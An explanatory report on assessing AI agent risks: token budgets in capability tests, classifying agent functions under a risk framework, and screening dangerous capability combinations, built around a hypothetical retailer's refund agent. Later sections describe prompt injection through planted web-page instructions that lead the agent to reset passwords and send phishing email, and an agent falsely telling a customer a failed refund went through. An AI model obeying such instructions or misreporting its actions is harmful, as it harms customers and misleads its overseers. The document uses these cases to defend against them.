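Elicitation probabilities mostly measure how likely a model is to do something it already can. A developer also needs to know which abilities a test misses, even when the model tries, because it allows too little time or provides the wrong tools. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that tests with these limits greatly underestimate what models can do on some tasks.

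Much of this evidence concerns the number of tokens that a test allows. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a token limit is like a time limit in an exam. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, worked with Irregular to study the effect of raising the limit on cybersecurity tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI, explains that until recently extra tokens rarely changed results, because models got stuck or lost track of what they were doing. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual amount. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

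In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported how token limits affect a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon on cybersecurity tasks was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. In one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert around 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so tests with a low limit underestimate a model's ability on the tasks that would most worry an assessor.

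Raising the limit doesn't help everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The study raised the token limits, summarised earlier work when it grew too long, and let the models submit up to 999 answers. The table shows the average gain from the study's budget over the largest budget in common use.

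| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
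| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3* |

*In HealthBench's own points.

McFadyen and colleagues found smaller gains in software than AISI's July report did on the same two benchmarks because they measured from a higher starting point. AISI found an improvement of about 25 per cent counting from 1 million tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues counted from the larger budgets that some testers already use. On HealthBench, models gained almost nothing even from more than 600 times the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when it gets no clear sign of whether it is right.

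The two large gains are uncertain. They varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems. The scoring was also generous, because a model passed if any of its answers was correct. This is reasonable for a computer attack, where the attacker can see which attempt worked, but less so for a person who receives 20 sets of laboratory instructions and can't tell which is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they didn't.

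Other researchers have found that the benefits of extra effort shrink or run out. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on a mixture of tasks and found that performance plateaued as runs got longer. Running several attempts in parallel had limited benefit because the models often couldn't identify the best of their own answers. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that performance improved steadily from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but with smaller gains at the higher end. Past a certain point, starting several fresh attempts was a better use of tokens than continuing one long run.

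Tools can make an even larger difference than tokens. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark about judging scientific ideas, models scored close to zero on one group of questions when they had to answer directly, but got about two-thirds right when they could use tools to search a fixed collection of evidence.

### Deciding how hard to look

Testers can always try harder, so they need some way to decide when they have done enough. Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive because testers repeat many tasks many times. But an attacker hoping to break into a company needs only one success, and would consider $60 a small sum.

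Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the token limit is very low, because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the limit rises, then increases again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests finding the token limit at which cost per success is lowest. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but an attacker who expects a large reward may be willing to spend well beyond that point. Testers who stop there could miss a capability that is expensive to use but still worth the price to such an attacker.

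It makes more sense for a developer to base its elicitation effort on the resources an attacker could have. In their review of safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues gave one developer 75 per cent for justifying its elicitation methods because it had promised to match the resources of the attackers that concerned it, but they wanted more detail on what it assumed those resources to be. Without a figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether its tests were thorough.

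Even a determined effort to measure a model's capabilities may underestimate them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) tried to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities, partly by training it further. It lists several reasons why the results might still be too low, including a shortage of expert-written training data and the use of fairly simple tools.

Some evaluators deliberately limit how many tokens a model can use in a test. AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens in its standard cybersecurity tests because, without one, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. The limit makes models easier to compare, but AISI acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do.

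Low budget limits can also distort comparisons between models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a common shortcut in which a developer shows that a new model is no more capable than an older one already considered safe. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally score higher and solve harder tasks at large budgets. A comparison at a small budget could therefore make a new model look closer to the old one than it is.

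Testers can make the opposite mistake if they keep adjusting their prompts until the model does well on one set of questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, calls this one of the most common and serious errors in elicitation. It recommends that testers try out ideas on two to five questions, refine them on 70 to 80 per cent of the rest, and keep the remaining questions for the final result, though the exact shares matter less than keeping the sets separate.

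The retailer only needs to find out what its customers could get the refund agent to do, so it doesn't need to match the effort of a developer or a government institute. If each session stops after 50,000 tokens, nobody can give the agent 50 million in one conversation, although a patient attacker could open many sessions and carry notes from one to the next. The retailer should therefore include the limit in the boundary statement as part of the system's configuration, and reopen the scope if anyone increases it.

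Testers can concentrate on the combinations of tools that could do the most damage, starting with those that include the Python interpreter. They could ask the agent to find a weakness in a copy of the retailer's ticket system, first within the normal session limit and then over several sessions. If the agent fails under both conditions, the inventory entry should give the number of attempts, the token limit and the date.

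## Functions that fit two categories or none

Assessors file each function they find under a capability category, which the team uses to look up risks in the register. Some functions fit two categories or none. If assessors file a function under the wrong category, or under only one of two that apply, the team may miss some of its risks.

A straddling function meets the definition of two categories or doesn't fit any of them well. A model's skills and behaviour can be similarly hard to categorise.

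| What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|
| A function meets two definitions | The refund agent promises a refund by email |
| A function meets no definition well | An agent opens parcel lockers |
| One skill creates risks in two areas | Programming skill helps with both software development and cyberattacks |
| A behaviour could be a capability or a propensity | An agent deceives customers |

As of February 2026, GovTech's guide for developers had no rule for functions that fit two categories or none. GovTech gives two easy examples of matching a function to a category. Sending emails autonomously is Official Communication, and writing and running Python is Code Execution.

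GovTech's software for applying the framework doesn't settle the question either. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model reads about a system and ticks the capabilities the system seems to have, and a person then corrects the list. Users can tick several capabilities, but the ticks apply to the whole system, and nobody has to assign each function to a capability. In a small internal pilot, participants rated the tool's accuracy 4.4 out of 5, although one reported that it had missed a capability.

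### A refund promised by email

Suppose a customer complains about a broken kettle, and the refund agent emails back that the company will refund $150. The agent doesn't call the payment tool. No money has moved, but the customer now has a written promise from the company's address.

The email is an Official Communication under GovTech's definition, because it represents the company to an outsider, no person reviewed it, and it may create a legal obligation. It is also a Business Transaction, a category that includes "accepting or triggering contractual commitments". However, GovTech limits Business Transactions to those "within predefined authorisation limits". Read literally, this excludes a promise of $500, because the agent may refund only $200, even though promises above the limit most need attention. The draft register by Khoo and colleagues avoids this problem by listing transactions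 outside the limits as a risk of the category.

| Category | Risks in the draft register | Some of the suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
| Official Communication | Misleading people about whether a human wrote the message; inaccurate promises | Standard templates; human approval for sensitive matters |
| Business Transactions | Transactions outside the approved limits; leaked payment credentials | A separate program that carries out transactions; fraud detection |

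If the retailer files the promise only under Business Transactions, it will probably put its controls on the payment tool. A separate program that checks every payment would not check this email, because the agent didn't request a payment. If the retailer files the promise only under Official Communication, it may adopt templates that prevent the agent from improvising promises, but the reviewer has less reason to compare the amount with the $200 limit.

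Filing the promise under both categories raises four risks. Two of them, inaccurate promises and unauthorised transactions, are the same event here, a commitment the retailer never approved. The assessor can merge them into one entry, score it once, and consider the controls from both categories. Leaked payment credentials have nothing to do with a promise, and the retailer already has to consider them for ordinary refunds.

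After looking at both sets of controls, the retailer could also add one that neither category contains, by holding any outgoing email that mentions a refund until it finds a matching payment in its records.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows that a company can owe money because of what its chatbot tells a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the airline's cheaper bereavement fare after booking. Staff later told Moffatt that the airline didn't allow this.

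The chatbot had also linked to a page on the airline's site that contradicted its advice, according to DWW's *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice*. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares. The airline replied that Moffatt hadn't followed the proper procedure, Law360 reports in *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and rejected the idea.

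The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*.

An assessor could have filed the chatbot's answer under any of three ARC categories. It was a false statement in a conversation, which is a risk of Multimodal Understanding and Generation. It also resembled an inaccurate official promise, although a team might not think of website chat as official. And it led to a payment, although the chatbot didn't make the payment itself.

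The tribunal held the airline liable for careless information and didn't need to find that the chatbot had made a contract. A team that asked only whether its chatbot could enter into contracts might have answered no, left out Business Transactions, and overlooked the financial risk. The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal in one Canadian province, so courts elsewhere may decide differently, but it is still a good reason for the retailer to include promises made in chat in the same entry as promises made by email.

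### Vibe Coder's missing category

Khoo and colleagues' own example contains a function that is hard to place. Vibe Coder, their hypothetical agent for people who can't program, writes a web app and runs it locally so the user can preview it. If the user is satisfied, Vibe Coder automatically deploys the app to a staging environment, a site for testing software before its release.

Khoo and colleagues list seven capabilities for Vibe Coder but omit Other Programmatic Interfaces without explaining why. They define that category to include pushing code to a remote repository and invoking cloud services, and deploying an app usually involves one or the other. They may have considered deployment part of System Management, which is on their list, or assumed the app would be deployed to a staging environment on the same machine.

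To find out how much the omission matters, an assessor can count the risks in Khoo and colleagues' draft register.

| Source of risk | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Components and design, which apply to every agent | 18 |
| Planning and Goal Management | 2 |
| Tool Use | 1 |
| Natural Language Communication (under its merged name) | 6 |
| Internet and Search Access | 2 |
| Code Execution | 2 |
| File and Data Management | 4 |
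| System Management | 2 |
| **Total for Vibe Coder as listed** | **37** |
| Other Programmatic Interfaces, if added | 1 |

The extra risk is that the agent misuses an interface it doesn't know well. Khoo and colleagues consider this most likely with custom-built interfaces, and the obvious control in their list is proper documentation. For an app deployed only to a test site through a well-known hosting service, the risk might not reach the relevance threshold, so leaving out the category has little effect on the assessment.

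The total of 37 differs from the 48 applicable risks that Khoo and colleagues report for Vibe Coder. Their figure can't come from this register, which contains only 46 risks in total. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* also has 46. Khoo and colleagues probably took some figures from a longer draft, because they also refer to risks numbered 53 and 54. Anyone who uses the example as a benchmark should recount from the register.

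The omission would have mattered more a few months earlier. The September 2025 edition of GovTech Singapore's register listed two risks under Other Programmatic Interfaces: leaking sensitive data and supply chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software that other programs rely on. Both are serious for an agent that publishes code.

An assessor who isn't sure whether a category applies can start by looking up what it would add to the assessment. If it adds nothing new, the team doesn't need to settle the definition. If it adds a serious risk, the team should include the category even if the fit is doubtful. The answer holds only for one edition of the register, so the assessor should check again after an update.

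A team that relies only on definitions can also miss risks. GovTech's website includes integration with external systems through APIs in its definitions of both Code Execution and Other Programmatic Interfaces. A team could reasonably decide that Code Execution already covers Vibe Coder's deployments, but it wouldn't find the interface risk under that category.

### Four possible rules

An organisation with many agents needs a consistent way to handle functions that fit two categories, or two teams will classify the same function differently. It has four main options.

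| Rule | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| List the function under both categories and merge the risks | More risks to look up, and duplicates to remove | Functions that fit no category |
| Choose the more severe category | The assessor has to judge severity before scoring any risks | The other category's risks disappear |
| Choose the category that matches the main purpose | Very little | Accidents and misuse unrelated to the purpose |
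| Create a new category | Someone has to write its risks and controls | Comparisons with systems assessed under the old categories |

Listing a function twice can make a system look riskier than it is. In September 2025, GovTech Singapore listed the same six risks under Natural Language Communication and under Multimodal Understanding and Generation. A chatbot that handled both text and pictures would have had 12 entries for six risks. An organisation that follows Khoo and colleagues in treating systems with more capabilities as riskier should merge duplicate entries and count distinct risks rather than categories.

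Some entries that look like duplicates should stay separate. The draft register lists prompt injection three times, once each for websites, content on a computer screen, and files. An attacker may find one of these routes much easier than another, so each needs its own likelihood score. Khoo and colleagues point out that the controls for such risks often overlap, so three entries needn't mean three times as much work. A reasonable test for duplicates is whether two entries describe the same event happening by the same route, as the two entries for the promised refund do.

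Software can help with part of the merging. Foo and colleagues give every risk and control an identification number, so a program can easily remove a control that appears twice. But a person still has to recognise that inaccurate promises and unauthorised transactions describe the same event in one particular system.

Choosing the more severe option works better for a single rating than for a list of categories. The TrustX framework can sensibly give a group of agents the rating of its riskiest member, but an assessor who chooses between categories this way loses information. Business Transactions sounds more severe than Official Communication, so the assessor would drop the risk of inaccurate promises, which best describes the refund email. Severity also depends on the circumstances, since a careless official email to a regulator could do far more harm than a mistaken $20 refund.

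Filing a function by its main purpose is quick, and different teams are likely to agree on the answer. It is useful for reporting, for example when a manager wants to know how many of the company's agents handle payments, but much less useful for finding risks. The retailer gave the refund agent an email account to keep customers informed, and a team that considers only that purpose could miss the risk that the agent promises them money. An attacker could also use the account for something the retailer never intended.

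For most organisations that deploy agents, the best default is to list a function that fits two categories under both. If reports need a single label, the assessor can choose one based on the function's main purpose, as long as the team still looks up the risks of both categories. The team can judge severity later, when it scores the risks.

### When no category fits

Listing a function under two categories doesn't help if it fits neither. Suppose the retailer lets the refund agent open parcel lockers so that customers can collect replacements. Khoo and colleagues mention that tools make it possible to control devices, but ARC has no capability category for physical equipment. The closest is Other Programmatic Interfaces, because the agent would send its commands through an API.

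The only risk in that category is the misuse of an unfamiliar interface. An assessor who stopped there would miss a thief who persuades the agent to open someone else's locker, or a door that injures a customer. The framework has a place for such outcomes, because Khoo and colleagues include physical harm to users among their hazards, but the assessor has to write these risks without help from the register.

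A "physical equipment" category would be worthwhile if several of the retailer's systems opened doors or moved goods, because the next team would find the risks already written down. For a single function, it is easier to use the closest category and add the missing risks to that system's entry.

A new category can also give false reassurance. Khoo and colleagues suggest that organisations keep a risk in the register only if academic research or real cases support it. This sensibly keeps out speculation, but a category for a new kind of function might then be almost empty, which the team could mistake for evidence of safety. To avoid this, the team can record plausible but unproven risks in the system's own assessment until there is enough evidence to add them to the register.

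Some risks are better handled outside capability categories altogether. In September 2025, GovTech Singapore listed under System Management the risk that an agent might increase its own privileges. In the December register, the same risk comes under roles and access controls, which every team has to assess. The interception of messages between agents also moved, from a category called Agent Communication to the register's section on system design. When a risk applies to every agent, a team can't miss it by choosing the wrong category. The drawback is that teams with very simple agents also have to consider it, if only to write a sentence explaining why it doesn't apply.

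### How Boeing classified MCAS

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner shows what can go wrong when engineers treat a new function as part of a familiar one. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when it was pointing too high relative to the airflow. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

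Aircraft normally use the stabiliser for trim, which balances the aircraft so that the pilot doesn't have to hold constant pressure on the controls. Boeing's MCAS used the stabiliser to change how heavy the controls felt. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel drawn from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded in 2019 that the regulations had never accounted for this use. The panel believed the FAA would probably have required a separate analysis if its technical staff had known the full details.

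Boeing had a reason to present MCAS as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) quotes minutes of a 2013 meeting where Boeing employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and more pilot training. They proposed describing it as part of speed trim outside the company.

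Boeing also had to classify the danger of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. Its functional hazard assessment rated this "major" in normal flight, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to the Indonesian investigators' 2019 report on the first crash, the rating meant Boeing didn't have to do the more rigorous failure analyses required for the two higher levels.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, examined the simulator tests behind that rating. Boeing had made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but hadn't simulated a faulty sensor as the cause. The test pilots therefore didn't face the other warnings that the same fault set off for the crews of the two aircraft, such as a shaking control column and alerts about airspeed and altitude.

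Boeing didn't assess MCAS as a whole either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that none of the certification documents submitted to the FAA evaluated it as a complete and integrated function. Information about MCAS was scattered among separate documents and groups, and Boeing didn't consistently update its safety assessments as the design changed. During flight testing, for example, Boeing increased MCAS's maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

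Classification was only one of several causes. Investigators also criticised the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, and, in the first crash, the airline's maintenance. But the case shows a danger in listing a function under two categories. If one specialist reviews the refund promise as an email and another reviews it as a transaction, each may assess only part of it. The inventory should describe the whole function in one entry, including its tools, limits and effects, and both categories should refer to that entry.

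The case is also a reason to let someone other than the developers settle doubtful classifications. Developers who expect one category to bring more work have an incentive to choose the other, even if they don't intend to hide anything. The central team that Khoo and colleagues recommend for auditing developers' declarations could settle these classifications too.

### One skill with two uses

Developers of frontier models have a similar problem with skills, because a skill can be useful in one area and dangerous in another. Programming and cybersecurity are the clearest example. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among member companies, describes the use of language models in cybersecurity as inherently dual-use. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help a defender fix it or an attacker exploit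 it.

The overlap is visible in the tests companies use. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited in connection with cyber risks. Eight are about security, but the ninth, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in ordinary software projects. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all cited it.

AISI found that larger token limits help with software tasks as well as cyberattacks, which is consistent with both relying on the same skill. The shared benefit could also arise because both kinds of task let a model check its own work.

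A programming score can give a developer early warning of cyber capabilities, but it can't replace a cyber test. An attacker may also need to gather information about a target, trick employees and move through a network without detection. The Frontier Model Forum lists separate tests for these skills and advises companies to consider several evaluations together when deciding whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold.

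The rules for functions that fit two categories give very different results for programming. A developer that filed it by its main purpose would put it under software development and might not look for its use in attacks. A developer that filed it under the more severe category, cybersecurity, would have to treat every request to fix a bug as a potential attack. Listing programming under both avoids these problems. The software development entry can cover bad code that harms the model's own users, while the cybersecurity entry covers help for attackers. One set of test results can inform both entries, but each needs its own scores and controls.

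Attack and defence are harder to separate in controls than in entries. The Forum lists removing selected knowledge or abilities from a model as a possible safeguard. If attack and defence depend on the same skill, removing it will probably make the model worse at defence too. Companies may therefore decide to accept some risk in return for better defence, and the Forum says they have to weigh such benefits. They should record the capability before making that decision.

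Companies also define cybersecurity differently. In January 2026, one of Meta's cyber thresholds concerned widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. The cyber thresholds that the Forum quotes for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't mention scams. A model that runs scams may depend more on persuasion than on hacking, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. The ability to run scams could therefore count as a cyber risk at one company and as neither a cyber nor a persuasion risk at another. Anyone comparing two developers' results needs to check which skills each included under the same heading.

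### Tests that measure several abilities at once

Using one test for each category would not settle these questions, because most test items require several abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a method called ADeLe to measure what each item demands.

They had a language model rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, using written instructions for each scale. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, knowledge of different subjects, and other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual the question is. A score of 0 means the question makes no demand of that kind, and 5 or more means a very high demand.

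The researchers then compared these demands with the results of 15 models. A model usually succeeds less often as the demand on a scale rises. They defined its ability on that scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. This gives each model a profile of 18 abilities instead of one score for each benchmark.

The ratings showed that some benchmarks measure more than their names suggest. One set of civil service examination questions, intended to test logical reasoning, also required specialised knowledge and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, so a model could fail it without being bad at logic. Using the ratings, the researchers predicted with about 88 per cent accuracy whether well-known models such as GPT-4o would answer individual questions correctly. This suggests that the scales measure something real, although the models are now old and the questions are much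 simpler than the work of an agent with tools.

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Benchmark Profiling*. They identified the parts of three models that seemed most important for each of ten abilities, disabled those parts, and measured how far scores on ten benchmarks fell. Most of the benchmarks depended on several abilities, and benchmarks with similar labels could depend on different mixtures of them. The two studies are unlikely to share errors, since one rated the questions and the other altered the models.

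Assessors should be careful when generalizing from a test result to a category. Suppose the refund agent gets the amount wrong when a customer returns two items from a discounted order of five. It may have misread the returns policy, made an arithmetic mistake or looked up the wrong order. The inventory should record that the agent failed at this kind of refund, not that it can't do arithmetic.

If the retailer needs to know why the agent fails, testers can change one demand at a time. They could repeat the request with round numbers, then with a shorter policy, then with the correct order already open. If only the round numbers help, arithmetic is the likely problem. If the agent does better when it uses its Python interpreter for the calculation, it can do the task but doesn't always choose the right tool.

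### Deception as an ability and a tendency

Deception is hard to classify because it can mean something a system is able to do or something it tends to do. In its September 2025 register, GovTech Singapore treated it as a risk of a capability, listing deceptive behaviour in pursuit of other goals under Reasoning and Problem-Solving. The December register has neither that category nor that risk. Its closest entry, which applies to every agent, is poor alignment of the language model, meaning that the model's behaviour doesn't reliably match what users and the organisation want.

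After the change, a team can no longer miss the risk by deciding that its agent doesn't do much reasoning. But a team that reads only about poor alignment may check whether the agent follows its instructions and never think to test whether it lies.

An assessor could define deception as an ability combined with a propensity, as OpenAI does with sandbagging. This describes the danger well, but an assessor who sees no sign of the propensity could then remove deception from the inventory, even though a new instruction might bring out the behaviour. The inventory entry should therefore depend on the ability alone.

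The ability to deceive and the tendency to deceive also need different tests. To find out whether the refund agent can deceive a customer, testers can tell a copy of it to do so and see whether people believe the result. Testing whether it tends to deceive requires them to create a situation in which a false statement would help the agent, then see what it does without being asked to deceive.

Suppose the payment tool returns an error, and the agent tells the customer that the refund has gone through. The agent may have misunderstood the error or made a false statement to close the complaint. The customer is just as badly off either way. Without knowing the cause, the retailer can guard against both by checking every statement about a completed refund against the payment records.

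The cause does matter for predicting how the agent will behave later. Testers could run the failed payment several hundred times in a test copy, half of them with an instruction to close as many complaints as possible. If the cause is a simple misunderstanding, false reports should be about equally common in both halves. If they are much more common with the instruction, the retailer has evidence of a propensity to deceive under that kind of pressure. It should then raise the likelihood score and reconsider any instruction that rewards the agent for closing complaints.

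## How a narrow scope leaves risk unassessed

Suppose the retailer's assessor lists the refund agent's functions from memory and forgets password resets, the agent's only function under System Management. The assessor then writes "none" beside that category, and the inventory has nine capabilities instead of ten. The rest of the assessment goes ahead as usual, and nothing in it looks wrong.

### What disappears with password resets

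With all ten capabilities in the inventory, the draft register by Khoo and colleagues gives the retailer 42 risks to consider. Of these, 18 apply to every agent and 24 come from particular capabilities. If the inventory omits System Management, the total falls to 40. GovTech tells developers to map the risks of "each identified capability", so they don't look up the two missing risks, incorrect system settings and overloaded systems.

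Leaving these risks out of scope also leaves out three controls. Two are almost identical and limit how many queries the agent can send to outside systems at once. The third has the team log the system's health and alert developers to abnormal readings.

Some controls seem to be listed a row or so away from the risks they address. For example, limits on what an agent can change within system resources appear beside the risk of exposing sensitive data, although they fit the risk of incorrect settings much better. LatticeFlow AI's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, a copy of the register with fuller descriptions, has the same arrangement, but describes this control as a way to prevent bad configuration changes. An assessor who had left out System Management would still, by luck, find the control under File and Data Management.

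By leaving out password resets, the retailer misses only two of the register's 42 risks, both minor. But it also misses account theft, which is more serious and isn't in the register. An assessor who had included password resets would have had a reason to ask who might request one, write down the risk and look for a control. The register recommends confirming suspicious payments through a separate channel, and the retailer could adapt this by sending every reset link to the email address already on the account.

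The omission also distorts the scores of risks that stay on the list. In their research assistant example, Khoo and colleagues give weak tool authentication an impact score of only 1 because the system can't take privileged actions. That is reasonable for a tool that only searches the web. The refund agent's assessor would score the same risk by considering only refunds of up to $200 each, not stolen accounts. If this lowers the impact score from 4 to 2, the risk falls below all three of GovTech Singapore's example thresholds, and controls for it are no longer mandatory.

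| Risk | With password resets in the inventory | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect system settings | Scored | Never looked up |
| Overloaded systems | Scored | Never looked up |
| Weak checks on who may use a tool | Scored with stolen accounts in mind | Scored with refunds and orders in mind |
| Overly broad permissions | The team reviews the permission to change login details | The permission probably stays in place without review |
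| Slow detection of failures | The team can count resets and notice a sudden rise | Nobody counts resets |
| Account theft | The assessor can add it to the system's own entry | Nobody writes it down |

### Why the residual-risk step doesn't recover the loss

After choosing controls, the team estimates how much risk remains. Suppose each risk *i* would cost the retailer an average of *Lᵢ* a year without controls, and the controls prevent a fraction *eᵢ* of that loss. The true remaining loss is

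*R = Σ Lᵢ(1 − eᵢ) + Σ Lⱼ*

where the first sum covers the risks on the list and the second covers those that nobody listed. The unlisted risks count in full because nobody has chosen controls for them, although a general control may happen to reduce some of them. The team can calculate only the first sum.

For example, suppose the listed risks would cost $500,000 a year and the controls prevent 90 per cent of those losses. The team reports a residual risk of $50,000. If account theft, which is unlisted, would cost another $200,000, the true figure is $250,000, five times the estimate. If the team then improves its controls to prevent 98 per cent of the listed losses, its estimate falls to $10,000, but the true figure falls only to $210,000, which is 21 times the estimate.

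Khoo and colleagues intend this step to uncover gaps, and they admit that residual risks are intrinsically difficult to find. Besides interactions between capabilities, they name weak controls as a common source, such as a filter that was trained on past attacks and fails to recognise a new one. To find either kind of risk, the team starts from something it has already written down. It can ask how a thief might defeat an identity check only if it knows that the agent performs one, and it can consider how resets interact with refunds only if both are in the inventory.

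Someone might still discover the missing function at this stage. Khoo and colleagues require every team to log the model's inputs and outputs and review them regularly, and a reviewer could come across a password reset. But resets are so rare that a sample of sessions will probably contain none. A tester who tries to misuse the agent might find the function sooner. In either case, the team would have to correct the inventory, then repeat the lookup, the scoring and the choice of controls.

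### Combinations of capabilities

The assessor also misses every combination that includes the omitted capability. A list of *n* capabilities contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten capabilities form 45 pairs. Leaving out System Management removes nine of these pairs, a fifth of the total, and 36 of the 120 possible groups of three. In general, omitting one capability from a list of *n* removes 2/*n* of the pairs and 3/*n* of the groups of three.

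Most combinations of capabilities, such as filing a ticket about a password reset, add little danger, but some pairs create a risk that neither capability has alone. Suppose the agent checks a customer's identity before a password reset by asking what they last bought. A thief could give the customer's name in one chat, coax the agent into revealing a recent order, and then use that order to pass the check in another chat. An assessor who considered order look-ups and resets separately would miss this attack, because the look-ups would seem to leak only a little private information and the resets would seem protected by the identity check.

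Web search adds a different danger. If the agent reads a page containing planted instructions, it might start resetting passwords even though the customer in the chat never asked it to. Email makes this worse, because the agent could then send customers a genuine-looking message from the company's address telling them to log in at a fake website. This attack combines web search, password resets and email, so an assessor who looked only at pairs of capabilities might miss it.

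Each entry in the ARC framework's draft register belongs to a single component, design feature or capability, so combinations of these have no entries, scores or recommended controls. Khoo and colleagues mention risks from combinations only as a source of residual risk, which the team considers after choosing its controls, and they don't describe a way of finding them.

It would be better to consider combinations as soon as the inventory is complete. At two minutes each, the refund agent's 45 pairs would take an hour and a half, and the 120 groups of three another four hours. That is practical for one agent, but an organisation with hundreds needs a quicker way to find the dangerous combinations.

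### Two rules for screening combinations

In 2025 Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three properties may follow instructions planted on a web page, collect private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one property prevents this attack.

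Later that year, Meta proposed a broader version, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check.

| Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to untrusted content | Processing untrustworthy input | Customers' messages and web pages |
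| Access to private data | Access to private data or sensitive systems | Order records and customers' login details |
| Ability to communicate externally | Ability to change things or communicate externally | Email, refunds, order changes and password resets |

The refund agent has all three properties under both rules, even if the assessor forgets to list password resets. An advantage of such broad tests is that they can flag a dangerous agent from an incomplete inventory. But because the result is the same either way, the assessor can't tell from it that anything is missing.

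For a simpler agent, one omission can change the result. The retailer might have another agent that only answers general questions and resets passwords. If the assessor forgets the resets, this agent seems to have just one of Meta's properties, exposure to untrustworthy input, and it passes easily. With resets included, it also has access to a sensitive system and the ability to change it. The lethal trifecta is less helpful here, because a thief can use a reset to take over an account without the agent sending out any data.

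Willison welcomed Meta's rule but pointed out that two properties can be enough to cause harm: an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may be dangerous even without private data. For example, an agent that reads web pages and posts on the company's public account could be tricked into publishing a false product recall. Meta's answer is that any system that matters counts as sensitive, which would give this agent all three properties. The result then depends on whether the assessor counts the public account as sensitive.

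Meta also acknowledged that the rule addresses prompt injection and doesn't protect against every other problem, such as an agent's mistakes. Even without an attacker, the refund agent might reset the wrong account because two customers have the same name. Counting properties per session also has a weakness if the agent has a memory, because a planted instruction could stay there until a later session in which the agent has different tools.

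The retailer can't afford to have someone approve every reply, but the agent performs only about two resets a day, and an employee could approve each one in a few minutes. Because the assessor forgot about resets, they also missed this control, which is one of the cheapest available.

### Three explanations for a missed risk

An AI system's owner may fail to prevent harm the system causes for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. People often conclude that the owner failed to foresee the harm, but that is only one of the possible reasons.

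| Explanation | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed the capability or behaviour | It doesn't appear in the inventory or the risk assessment | Widen the scope |
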